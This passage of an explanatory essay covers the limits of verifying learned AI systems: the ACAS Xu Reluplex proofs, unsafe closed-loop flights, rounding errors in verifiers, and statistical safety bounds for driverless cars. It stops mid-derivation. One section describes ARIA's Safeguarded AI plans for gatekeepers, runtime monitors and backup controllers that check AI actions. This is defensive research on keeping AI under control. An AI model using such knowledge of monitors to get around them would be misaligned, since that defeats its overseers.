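# Why learned AI systems cannot be fully verified against a specification, and what audits, logs, explanations and appeals can deliver

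## What it means to check a learned model against a specification

Machine learning produces a computer program from examples. A developer collects past cases, chooses a mathematical form with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and runs a procedure that sets them so that the program's outputs come close to the known answers. The resulting program is called a learned model, and its behaviour comes from the fitted parameters rather than from rules that somebody wrote down. Banks use learned models to score loan applicants, hospitals use them to read scans, and car makers use them to recognise pedestrians. Regulators and courts usually ask whether such a model meets its specification, as they would for a product of older engineering. For most learned models, testers cannot answer yes or no, but they can state how often the model fails and in which conditions, with a given level of confidence.

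Sorting is an ideal case for checking in the older sense. The complete specification for a program that sorts a list of numbers is that the output contains the same numbers as the input, each as often as before, in an order that never decreases. This determines whether an output is right for any list, and it also makes it possible to prove that a program always sorts correctly. Insertion sort, a simple method, goes through the list from left to right and inserts each number at its place among those already handled. After one step, the handled part holds a single number, so it is in order. If it is in order after k steps, and the program places the next number after every number that is not larger and before every number that is, then it is still in order after k + 1 steps. No step loses or adds a number. By induction, the whole list ends up sorted, whatever its length, and the proof doesn't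 require running the program.

A loan decision is harder to specify than sorting a list. Suppose a bank has records of past borrowers' income, debts, years in the job, and whether they repaid. It trains a model that takes a new applicant's income, debts and years in the job and outputs "will repay" or "will default". The equivalent of the sorting sentence would be "Output 'will default' for exactly those applicants who will default". That is clear, but nobody can apply it on the day of the decision, because the outcome isn't known yet. If the bank turns an applicant away, it never learns whether they would have repaid. The bank has examples and the aim of making few errors, but these don't amount to a specification.

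### The terms

A *specification* is a precise statement of what a system must do, or must never do, for a stated set of inputs. *Verification* means showing that a system meets its specification, either by proof over all the stated inputs or by testing a sample of them. *Validation* means showing that the specification and the system serve the real purpose in the real setting. *Machine Learning in Production* (Kästner, 2025), a software engineering textbook, illustrates the difference with a function that returns the date after a given date. The function can pass verification by passing every test against a specification for the Gregorian calendar, but still fail validation because the customer needed the Hebrew calendar.

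The useful measure for the loan model is its *failure rate*, the share of cases, under stated operating conditions, in which it breaks its requirement. *Operating conditions* are the mix of inputs and circumstances in which the system operates, and a failure rate means little without them. A model that errs on 6% of salaried applicants in a growing economy might err on 12% of freelancers in a recession. Engineers use the term *distribution shift* for such a difference between the data used to build or test a model and the data it receives in use. Since testers see only a sample of cases, they report a bound on the failure rate with a *confidence level*, which is how often the procedure would give a correct bound if they repeated it.

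An *audit* is an examination of a system against stated criteria, by its owner or an outsider, that ends in a reported finding. *Auditing of AI* (2024) compares this with accountancy: auditors check financial transactions for correctness, completeness and legality, and they can check the design and use of an AI system for technical robustness and legal compliance. The comparison holds only if the criteria for the AI system are as clear as an accountant's criteria for a balanced ledger. A *log* is an automatic record of a system's inputs, outputs, version and events. An *explanation* is an account of why the system gave a certain output, drawn from the model itself or from an approximation of it.

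*Contestability* is the practical ability of an affected person to challenge a decision and have it corrected. Audits, logs and explanations do not guarantee it. A bank, for example, can keep a perfect log of refusals and never tell applicants about it. *Transparency, Compliance, And Contestability When Code Is(n't) Law* (2022) points to European data protection law, which gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, although they cannot always find out that such a system is deciding about them. The paper also observes that published methods for auditing and documenting models rely on the operator being fairly honest, which a company with something to hide may not be.

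### Three claims in one sentence

People often say that learned systems "cannot be verified", which combines three claims with different grounds. The first is that a model trained on examples will be wrong about some cases, however well its developers work. The second is that no full specification exists, because nobody can write down the correct output for every input. The third is that proof is computationally hard, so showing that a large network has even a precisely defined property for all inputs may take more computation than is practical.

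The difficulty of proving something about a model is separate from the difficulty of specifying what the model should do. Suppose a credit scorecard adds up weighted points for five facts, including income. Proving that the score never falls as income rises only requires checking the sign of one weight, yet nobody can specify which applicants the scorecard ought to approve. A neural network trained to sort lists of twenty numbers has a complete specification, since each list has only one right answer, but proving that the network sorts every such list correctly might still be infeasible.

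The three also differ in how permanent they are. When the recorded facts do not determine the outcome, no algorithm working from those facts can eliminate the error. Error from having too few examples shrinks with more data and better methods. Whether a missing specification can be supplied depends on the task. People disagree about what makes a good photo caption, and no future tool will supply a rule they have not agreed on. For other tasks, engineers can write down part of what they want, sometimes a large part.

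Proof is difficult partly in principle and partly in practice. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, recall Rice's theorem, a classical result which implies that no tool can decide for every program whether that program is correct. Builders of proof tools therefore give up full automation, generality, or the guarantee of recognising every correct program as correct. But a trained network of fixed size is a much narrower case, where the obstacle is the time and computing power a proof takes, which depend on the available tools and hardware. Urban and Miné judged research on proof for learned systems to be still extremely limited, but that judgement describes the state of the art in 2021, not what is possible.

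### Why some error is built in

Training starts from n past loans. Write xᵢ for the recorded facts about borrower i, yᵢ for what that borrower did, and f for the model. The procedure adjusts the parameters of f to make the average loss small:

(1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

where the loss is a number that grows with the gap between output and outcome. It is an average, so a small gain on fifty ordinary borrowers can pay for a bad miss on one unusual borrower. No term in the formula forbids any particular mistake. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a report for the US Navy, describe the specification of such a system as "inductively defined": it is whatever the chosen data and the chosen training objective happen to imply. They then ask, reasonably, what one is supposed to verify against.

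Suppose next that 1,000 applicants look identical on paper, with the same income, debts and years in the job, and that 100 of them will default. The model receives the same input for each applicant, so it returns the same output. "Will repay" is wrong for the 100 who default, and "will default" is wrong for the 900 who would repay, so any fixed yes/no rule is wrong for at least 10% of these people. Randomizing the output cannot reduce the average error rate below 10%, because a rule that outputs "will default" with probability q has an average error rate of 0.1 × (1 − q) + 0.9 × q = 0.1 + 0.8q, which is lowest when q is zero.

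The same reasoning gives a minimum error rate for the whole population. Let p(x) be the share of applicants with recorded facts x who default. The lowest possible error rate for those applicants is the smaller of p(x) and 1 − p(x). Averaged over all applicants, this gives the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any model using only those facts can achieve. If 60% of applicants belong to a group with a 2% default rate, 30% to a group with a 10% rate and 10% to a group with a 40% rate, the Bayes error is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.40, or 8.2%.

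In this example, the rule with the lowest possible error rate approves everybody, because in no group do most people default. No bank would adopt it. If a default costs the bank ten times as much as turning away a good customer, the cheapest rule approves only the safest group. That rule is wrong about 34.2% of applicants, more than four times as many as the rule that approves everybody, but it cuts the cost per applicant from 0.82 to 0.45 (in units of one lost customer). In Kästner's medical example, one patient in 2,000 has cancer, so a program that always outputs "no cancer" is right more than 99.9% of the time but finds no cancer. The failure rate therefore depends on a prior, non-technical decision about which errors count and for how much.

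The floor on the error rate depends on which facts the bank has recorded about the applicants. Suppose one more fact splits the 1,000 lookalikes into a group of 900, of whom 36 default, and a group of 100, of whom 64 default. If the bank approves the larger group and refuses the smaller, it approves 36 people who default and refuses 36 who would have repaid. That is 72 errors in all, so the floor drops from 10% to 7.2%. Further facts might lower it again, but some errors will remain because the illness or redundancy that causes a default has often not happened yet when the bank decides. A model that outputs "one in ten" for all 1,000 is correct about the group. Errors arise when the lender turns that number into a yes or a no, as it has to.

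In practice, the bank knows the default rate for very few combinations of facts, not for all of them as assumed so far. Twenty yes/no facts about an applicant allow 2²⁰ combinations, a little over a million. A bank with records of 50,000 loans has seen at most 5% of them, and for the rest the model's output depends on their resemblance to cases in the records. Many rules fit the records equally well but give different outputs for the unseen combinations. The learning method picks one of these rules, typically a simple one, and the bank cannot confirm from the data that it is right for those combinations. The records are also skewed, because the bank learned outcomes only for people it lent to.

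Statistics are needed because we don't know which applicants will turn up, or how many of them will be of the kind that the model gets wrong. Most models are themselves deterministic, as Kästner stresses, so running the same scan through the same model a hundred times gives the same answer each time and doesn't show whether that answer is correct.

### What can still be specified

*When code isn't law* (Judge, Nitzberg and Russell, 2025) argues that systems built with deep learning, the training of large neural networks, "cannot be directly analyzed, specified, or audited against regulations", because their behaviour emerges from training rather than intentional design. The claim is right about direct analysis. In a tax program, a lawyer can find the lines that cap a deduction and compare them with the statute, but a neural network has no such lines. This is why inspecting the code works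 tolerably for tax software but reveals little about a neural network.

Judge and colleagues still want an expert agency to regulate AI, as in aviation and nuclear power. Its tools would be licensing, mandatory disclosures about training data and modelling, formal verification of system behaviour, and fast intervention. They would contain the risks of today's opaque models while supporting research into provably safe architectures. However, formal verification needs a specification, which they find is missing, so regulators would have to wait for that research or verify only the properties that somebody can already write down.

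Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, approach the problem through formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves things about programs. A proof tool needs three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to prove. It reports either that the property holds or that it fails, with a counterexample. For the part of a self-driving car that tells humans from other objects, they treat stating the property as an open research problem. They propose specifying the behavior of the whole vehicle instead. For example, the requirement to keep at least a minimum distance from every object while moving is precise and does not refer to a neural network.

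Specifying the behaviour of the whole car instead of its recogniser helps, but it shifts some of the difficulty without removing it. The distance rule is about real objects, which the car detects only through its sensors and recogniser, so a proof needs assumptions about the street and how the recogniser behaves on it. Seshia and colleagues concede that in rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to list the relevant variables. A lender has no equivalent of the minimum distance. It can wrap its model in ordinary code that refuses any loan above a fixed multiple of income, and prove that the wrapper works, but it can't specify "lend to those who will repay" for the whole bank any more than for the model.

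Kästner, by contrast, stops calling models "correct" at all. He argues that developers use machine learning precisely because they have no specification, so they should instead validate the model by asking whether it fits its purpose well enough. The answer depends on the use, since 99% accuracy may be excellent for a cancer prognosis and terrible for aircraft collision avoidance. But material in his own book supports a less sweeping view, that the loan model may lack a full specification but still has a partial one. If two customers differ only in income, a model that sets credit limits should never give the one with the higher income the lower limit. This requirement doesn't determine the limit, but it applies to every such pair, and a tester can look for violations using invented customers, without knowing their true creditworthiness.

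Kroll (2018) dissents most sharply in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, arguing that it is a category error to call a computer system an unknowable black box, because somebody chose to build it, decided that it was fit for a purpose and had reasons for thinking so. Reviewers can examine those reasons even where the arithmetic is inscrutable. They can ask who set the requirements, which alternatives those people considered and why they rejected them, and how they know that the system meets the requirements in practice. One of Kroll's examples is a credit model that has learned a correlation between good clothes and good income. Even if the correlation is strong, wearing nice clothes does not make anyone creditworthy, and a critical review should reject the model. Kroll calls it malpractice, not a limit of science, when an operator deploys a system without that kind of scrutiny.

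Kroll is right about the operator, but a clear purpose and flawless design records don't show how often the model fails. As Kästner remarks of software generally, a good process does not guarantee a good product. Kroll accepts that audits can never be guaranteed to uncover a system's whole mechanism, and that reviewers who need design records generally cannot get them. He also distrusts explanations, because a system can give a plausible explanation for a wrong output. In a more guarded report four years later, Kroll and Berzins acknowledge that traditional verification and validation may not apply directly to learned systems, and that even strong guarantees within fixed bounds rest on assumptions that are difficult to validate.

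Judge, Nitzberg and Russell write mainly about the learned function and Kroll mainly about the people who use it, so they disagree less than they appear to. A regulator can make demands of either the function or the people. In the lender's case, some possible demands compare as follows.

| Demand | Can somebody state it precisely? | Strongest check |
|---|---|---|
| The credit limit never falls when income alone rises | Yes, for every input | Proof for a simple model; often only a search for counterexamples for a large one |
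| At most 5% of next year's approved applicants default | Yes, for a population but not for a person | An estimate from a sample, good for as long as applicants and economy stay similar |
| The lender has a sound reason for every fact it feeds into the model | Partly; "sound" needs a judge | Reading the design records and questioning the staff |
| Every applicant gets the right answer | Not in a form that anyone can apply on the day | None |

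### Ordinary software is not fully verified either

A sceptic may object, with strong evidence, that all this is true of software in general. Kästner reports that developers rarely prove anything about their programs outside a few critical areas, such as operating systems and spacecraft control. Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021) acknowledge in *Feature Interactions on Steroids* that working engineers almost never see the strong formal specifications found in textbooks. *Model Correctness and Accuracy*, a Carnegie Mellon University slide deck, notes that "good enough" is a very common standard for conventional software too. In *On AI Ethics and Regulation*, Arkoudas lists examples of the terrible harm that can result. The flight software of the Boeing 737 Max was a main cause of two crashes that killed 346 people. A bug in an alarm system caused the 2003 North American blackout, which affected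 50 million people. A single line of code destroyed an Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, at a cost of some $370 million.

The first remaining difference between conventional software and learned models is that engineers can recognise a bug in conventional software. They may not have written a specification for their tax software, but they could write one, and every tax return would then be either right or wrong. Kästner and colleagues split such a program into parts that compute income, compute deductions and print the return. If the return is wrong, somebody can check each part against its own inputs to find the faulty one, and repairing it never makes the program as a whole less correct. They compare this program with a system that captions photographs using three learned models, which detect objects, propose sentences and rank those sentences. The system captioned one picture "A blender sitting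 on top of a cake", although the picture contained no blender. The first model had detected a blender with low confidence, the second had generated a clumsy phrase that included it, and the third had ranked that phrase above hundreds of others, so the error could be attributed to any of the three.

A second picture showed a teddy bear and a keyboard, and the system captioned it "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer". When researchers corrected the detector's output by hand, deleting the nonexistent computer, the caption got worse and included a person wearing glasses, who was not in the picture either. In a system with learned parts, an engineer cannot tell what to repair just from finding a wrong output, and repairing one part can make the whole system perform worse.

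Proofs have ruled out some kinds of error in ordinary software when somebody was willing to pay for them. Urban and Miné describe CompCert, a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine code) with a machine-checked proof that the translation preserves the meaning of the source. They also describe Astrée, which aircraft software developers use to establish that programs of up to a few million lines contain no run-time errors, such as the arithmetic overflow that destroyed the Ariane rocket. These proofs cover selected properties and do not establish that an aircraft is safe. Still, they support Kroll's claim that defects in ordinary software are a choice, since its makers could often have had fewer defects by spending more.

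For dangerous applications, the most important difference between conventional software and a neural network is how well its developers understand its inner workings. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues that when the required confidence is very high, testing is not enough, and engineers must also thoroughly understand how the system works inside. Programmers have much of that understanding of a conventional program because they wrote it. They can argue from the design that a certain failure cannot happen, and use tests to check the argument. The developers of a neural network did not write its parameters and cannot construct such an argument by reading them. This hardly matters for a shop's recommendation engine, because engineers have long experience of building around unreliable parts. But a team that puts a neural network into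 an aircraft can rely only on tests and on whatever properties of the network it can state precisely and prove.

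## An aircraft collision-avoidance network: what mathematical proof covers

Collision avoidance between aircraft is about the most favourable case for proving something about a neural network. The networks are small, they take a handful of numbers as input instead of images, and everyone agrees that failure means two aircraft coming too close. ACAS Xu, a system for unmanned aircraft, orders the aircraft to turn when another one threatens to come near. Its designers first computed the best order for each situation in a large grid and stored the results in a table of more than two gigabytes. Flight-certified hardware has little memory, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce the table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes the resulting prototype, a set of 45 networks totalling less than three megabytes.

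Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to the intruder, the intruder's relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It returns a score for each of five advisories ("clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right), and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. The system selects which network to run based on the previous advisory, which has five possibilities, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which the designers divided into nine steps.

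In *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, NASA researcher Goodloe cites ACAS Xu as a case where engineers have "actionable specifications", meaning requirements precise enough to test, prove or monitor. Engineers have these specifications because they already know how to build such a system by conventional means. Goodloe found no regulatory guidance in civil aviation for certifying learned software. Under the existing guidelines for the most critical flight software, testers should exercise every decision in the code with every possible outcome. This is easy to do for a neural network but means little, because the network's code hardly branches.

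Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient to rule out faulty advisories, because the inputs vary continuously and a simulation only covers the points it passes through. If 1.5 million starting situations were spread evenly over five inputs, each input would take only about 17 values. The distance input spans 60,760 feet, so its values would be about 3,800 feet apart, whereas a near mid-air collision means a horizontal separation of less than 500 feet.

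### How Reluplex works

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units in six layers of fifty. A unit adds up weighted values from the layer before and applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU) function, max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The unit is active if the sum is positive and inactive if it is negative. If we knew which units were active, the network would reduce to linear equations, and standard methods could check a property quickly. But which units are active depends on the input, and 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

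Reluplex, the method of Katz and colleagues, combines the network's equations, the permitted range of inputs and the condition that the desired property is violated, then searches for numbers that satisfy all of them at once. If it finds a solution, that solution gives an input on which the network violates the property. If it proves that no solution exists, the property holds for every input in the range, including those nobody simulated.

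A network adapted from the Reluplex paper is small enough to work through by hand. It has one input x, two hidden units and one output y. The first unit receives x, the second receives −x, and y is the sum of their outputs, so y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Reluplex gives each unit two variables, b for the value before the ReLU and f for the value after it, and temporarily allows f to differ from ReLU(b). The constraints are b₁ = x, b₂ = −x, y = f₁ + f₂, f₁ = ReLU(b₁) and f₂ = ReLU(b₂).

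Suppose we want to know whether some x between 0 and 1 gives a y of at least 0.5. All variables start at zero, which violates the condition on y, so the method raises y to 0.5. Now y no longer equals f₁ + f₂, so the method raises f₁ to 0.5. The linear equations hold again, but f₁ does not match ReLU(b₁), which is still zero, so the method raises b₁ to 0.5. This forces x to 0.5 and b₂ to −0.5. Since ReLU(−0.5) is zero and f₂ is already zero, all the constraints now hold. So x = 0.5 is a solution, and the method found it without treating the active and inactive states of a unit as separate cases.

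Proving that something is impossible usually takes more work. Suppose x ranges from −1 to 1 and the question is whether y can reach 1.5. f₁ and f₂ can each be as large as 1, so their separate bounds do not exclude a sum of 1.5, but no series of repairs will reach it. After several attempts, the method splits the problem into two cases, one where the first unit is active and one where it is inactive. If it is active, x is at least 0, so f₂ is 0 and y = x, which is at most 1. If it is inactive, x is at most 0, so f₁ is 0 and y = −x, which is also at most 1. Therefore y never reaches 1.5. Two units could have required four cases, but two were enough here because fixing the state of the first unit also determined the second.

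The same effect made the real networks manageable. The program split on a unit only after five repairs, and splitting on about a tenth of the units often determined all the rest. This is not guaranteed, because Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Their proof uses ReLUs to encode logic. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) equals 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network can therefore express any list of conditions of the form "a or b or c", and a tool that quickly analysed every network would also quickly determine whether all the conditions in any such list can be met at once.

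### What the proofs established

Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties and checked each on the networks it concerned.

| Property, simplified | Networks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
| 2. Similar situation: "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 |
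| 3 and 4. Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" | 42 each | Proved for all |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10. Consistent advisories in a given region, such as "strong right" when the intruder is near and approaching from the left | 1 each | Proved |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Violated |

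Of these 171 combinations of network and property, Reluplex proved 130, found violations in 36 and ran out of time on 5. The proofs of the first property took about 110 hours in total, and proving the sixth took 50 hours for a single network.

The researchers responded differently to the two kinds of violation. For property 8, Reluplex found an input for which the network's output differed from the lookup table. Simulations had already pointed to this discrepancy, and the remedy was to retrain the network. For property 2, the networks sometimes rated "clear of conflict" worst even when the intruder was far away, because they have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory. The researchers decided that this was acceptable, so they kept the networks and dropped the requirement. Even with a complete table to compare against, their first written requirement did not match what they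 wanted, and they learned this only when the proof failed.

### From one advisory to a whole flight

Julian and Kochenderfer, who helped develop Reluplex, later called its properties "only sanity checks" in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019). Each property concerns a single run of a network, whereas a collision results from a long sequence of runs. The network issues an advisory, the aircraft flies for a second, the positions change, and a different network may issue the next advisory. Julian and Kochenderfer proved safety over whole encounters for simpler systems that they built themselves, including one in which both aircraft fly at fixed speeds.

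Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the whole loop for the 45 original networks. They made assumptions that favoured the system, namely perfect sensors, immediate and exact obedience to every advisory, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They worked backwards from the collision, dividing all the ways the two aircraft can be dangerously close into 1,267,200 small sets. For each set, they computed where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and ran the networks to find which of those positions would have produced the advisory needed to reach that set. They repeated this step until no earlier position remained or the path led back beyond the system's range. A path that led beyond the range was a flight that starts safely and ends in a near collision. To keep the number of runs finite, they rounded positions,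 speeds and angles to a grid. They then replayed the flights they found on the original networks without rounding.

The search usually found a genuine near collision within a minute. In one case, the aircraft carrying the system is slow, and the two aircraft nearly collide even though the networks order a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range. In another, a fast intruder is catching up from behind, and the networks turn the slower aircraft back into the intruder's path as it is leaving it. Without the system, the two aircraft would have missed each other. Bak and Tran point out that average collision rates from simulation can hide such cases, because a system that prevents many collisions can still cause a few.

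The properties that Reluplex proved were true, but the system was still unsafe because nobody had shown that those properties together were enough to keep the aircraft apart. For example, a network that must never output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead can comply by ordering any turn, including one that comes too late or that a later advisory reverses.

Bak and Tran also proved, in 32 minutes, that no near collision occurs when the aircraft carrying the system flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof applies to a version of the system that rounds its inputs, and it covers the separation between aircraft only at one-second intervals. They found a near collision when using the original networks at 964.1 feet per second, slightly below that range.

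For comparison, they ran a hundred batches of 1.5 million random encounters under the same assumptions. With both aircraft at the same altitude, each batch contained about 17 near collisions, so simulation was enough to reveal a problem. With changing altitudes, near collisions occurred only about once in 21 million encounters, and never with the aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second. The case at 964.1 feet per second involved changing altitudes, and random sampling would have been very unlikely to find it.

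In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) show how to find properties that are enough to guarantee safety. They start from a simple control strategy already proved safe. In their running example, a car follows another car, and the existing proof identifies a set of safe situations and, for each one, the accelerations that keep the car within that set. The network must choose a permitted acceleration in every situation in the set. If a tool proves that it does, each step leads from one safe situation to another, so the guarantee has no time limit. For a version of collision avoidance with vertical manoeuvres, they proved safety in some scenarios and mapped the regions with counterexamples in others. The method requires a sound physical model and a safe strategy to start from.

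### Rounding errors in the proofs

The theorems are about networks that calculate with exact numbers. Computers use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds off the rest. In the common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. The result depends on the order of operations, and different processors may use different orders.

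Reluplex ran in floating point because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. The program measured its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations from the originals if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues concede that this "does not guarantee soundness", so the program could in principle report a false property as proven.

This problem arises in practice at VNN-COMP, a yearly competition among such tools, which researchers call verifiers. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another. They therefore scored the results twice, the second time accepting counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth. In the second scoring, the number of answers counted as incorrect or unsupported rose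 from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT, the runner-up, and from 2 to 20 for CORA, another verifier. Some of these answers may still be right. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that a tolerance changes the problem, so a proof of the exact property and a counterexample to the relaxed one can both be right.

Under the stricter 2026 rules, a counterexample can refute another tool's proof only if it violates the property, with no numerical tolerance, when the organisers run the network on a fixed reference installation. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this installation also rounds, so the most borderline cases have no answer that is independent of the software. Rounding does not affect the result for a property that holds by a wide margin. Verifiers can also have ordinary bugs. The organisers test for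 these with problems that all contain hidden violations, so any claimed proof is probably a mistake.

### What verifiers can handle now

Verifiers have become much faster since 2017. Reluplex needed days for some ACAS Xu properties, while the 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds for each. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, and the largest network in the competition had 138 million. The winner, α,β-CROWN, computes bounds on the values in each layer and splits the problem where the bounds are too loose. It settled 2,575 problems in the main part of the competition, 1,493 of them with a proof and the others with a counterexample.

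Some of these problems are requirements that an engineer would recognise. In one set, the task is to show that a network's predictions of power grid settings never exceed physical limits by more than a tolerance. Others concern the stability of a flying robot's controller, or estimates of how long an aircraft part will last.

For image recognition, the usual property is local robustness. A network N is robust at an image x₀ if N(x) = N(x₀) for every image x whose pixel values all lie within a small distance δ of those of x₀. In one set of problems from 2025, δ was 1/255, the smallest step in brightness that an ordinary image file records. The networks in that set labelled only about 60% of unaltered test images correctly, and a proof of robustness at a mislabelled image shows only that nearly identical images get the same wrong label. Even when the label is correct, the proof does not cover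 the next photograph, or the same object from a different angle. Another set of problems concerned a camera movement of about a hundredth of a millimetre. Goodloe says researchers work so much on robustness because they know very few other properties of image classifiers that they can state precisely.

The size of a network is a poor guide to how much a proof about it covers. For the network with 138 million parameters, the properties cover anything from changes to a single pixel to tiny changes in all 150,528 input values. That network was still the largest in the 2026 competition, which had thirteen verifiers and 3,618 problems. α,β-CROWN won again, and vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University created in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, came second. A new specification format allows properties that compare two runs of the same network, which are needed to prove,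 for example, that a higher income never lowers a credit limit. Most of the competition still concerns single runs. Sasaki describes another competition, ARCH-COMP, as its complement because it covers the behaviour of whole control loops.

### Proofs about outputs and surrounding systems

Engineers who cannot prove enough about a network can instead prove something about its outputs or about the system around it. Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the British research agency ARIA, takes this approach. The original plan, from early 2024, was to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through "gatekeepers" that verify its actions. Ammann, who directs the programme, writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the plan was revised in May 2026 because AI had advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now develops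 tools that let AI agents produce software and designs together with proofs that these meet their specifications. ARIA is also funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million.

One arrangement in the revised plan combines a main controller with a monitor and a backup controller, and engineers prove that the combination is safe. The main controller can then be an unverified network, as long as the monitor detects danger early enough for the backup to recover. A monitor could plausibly prevent the collision from behind that Bak and Tran found, because that danger depends on measured distances, headings and speeds. But a monitor also needs a specification. Goodloe notes that software can check during a flight whether an aircraft stays inside a permitted area, but not whether a classifier has correctly recognised a Persian cat.

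Ammann also relies on proof certificates, compact mathematical objects that are hard to find but much easier to check. To show that a controlled system never enters a dangerous state, it is enough to find a function V of the system's state that is at most 1 in every starting state, greater than 1 in every dangerous state, and never increases from one step to the next. V then stays at or below 1 however long the system runs, so the system never reaches a dangerous state. An AI system can search for V, and V may itself be a neural network, because a separate program checks the conditions. The check can still be demanding. If the controller is a neural network, a verifier is again needed to show that V never increases, and the networks in VNN-COMP's set of such problems have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

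Verifiers could also issue certificates for their results. Kaulen and colleagues want the competition eventually to require a checkable proof whenever a tool reports that a property holds. A simple, exact checker could then catch bugs and rounding errors in the verifier.

AI agents reduce the effort all of this takes. A proof checker accepts only valid steps, so it doesn't matter whether a mathematician or an AI agent wrote the proof. But if an AI agent writes a verifier that produces no certificates, users depend on the verifier's code being right. Ammann expects much from automation because proof effort has historically grown steeply with the size of the system. She argues that as proving gets easier, trust will depend mostly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to examine carefully. Easier proving would have helped with the five ACAS Xu checks that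 ran out of time, but it would not have supplied the missing requirement about whole flights.

### The 2026 incompleteness theorem

In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) argues that verification has a limit that no amount of computing power can remove. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. A million zeros have low complexity, while a list of a million coin flips almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the list will reproduce it. Hasan encodes a single action of an AI system as a string x containing the input, the output and the policy that the output must obey, and writes P(x) for the claim that the output obeys the policy. His theorem is that, for any sound system of formal proof, once n is large enough, the system cannot prove any statement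 of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n".

Suppose the system could prove, for arbitrarily large n, statements of the form "no program of length n or less prints x". Then a program could go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one that proves such a statement for a given n, and print the x in that statement. This program consists of a fixed part plus the digits of n, so its length grows only with the logarithm of n. For large n, it is therefore shorter than n and still prints x, which contradicts the statement.

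The theorem is correct, but the statements it covers are unprovable only because they include a claim about complexity. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that a formal system cannot prove that particular strings have complexity above a certain threshold. Adding P(x) to an unprovable claim does not make P(x) itself unprovable. Hasan nevertheless concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity, which is false for policies that a program can check case by case. For example, suppose a policy forbids advisories that order a turn of more than 3 degrees per second, and a record includes a million random sensor readings. The record is extremely complex, but a checker can read the turn rate and certify compliance without proving anything about the other data. Incompleteness does rule out such a check for some policies, such as a requirement that a program written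 by an AI must eventually stop, but that follows from much older results.

Hasan's theorem also concerns records of single actions, whereas Reluplex proves a statement about one fixed network and infinitely many inputs. Katz and colleagues showed that Reluplex, with exact arithmetic and enough time, always reaches a correct answer for the properties it accepts. Hasan's theorem therefore doesn't rule out the ACAS Xu proofs, Bak and Tran's analysis of whole flights, or certificates. Hasan recommends that AI systems attach a proof of compliance to each output, but someone must first write the policy in a form that a program can check.

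## Driverless cars: how much driving shows that a safety target is met

The proofs about collision-avoidance networks relied on five measured inputs and on properties that engineers could write down. A driverless car steers by camera images and other sensor readings, and nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels. Developers therefore count failures on the road and work out what safety claims the count supports. Waymo, Google's sister company, runs driverless taxis in several American cities and publishes its count, so we can compare a well-known forecast from 2016 with what happened.

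### The bound from a clean record

Suppose each trial fails with an unknown probability p, and the trials are independent, so that the result of one doesn't change the chances in another. The probability that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long clean run is very unlikely. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run would have a chance of only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

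Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but any rate above 1% would produce at least one failure in more than 95% of such test series.

If k of the n trials fail, the bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a chance of 5%:

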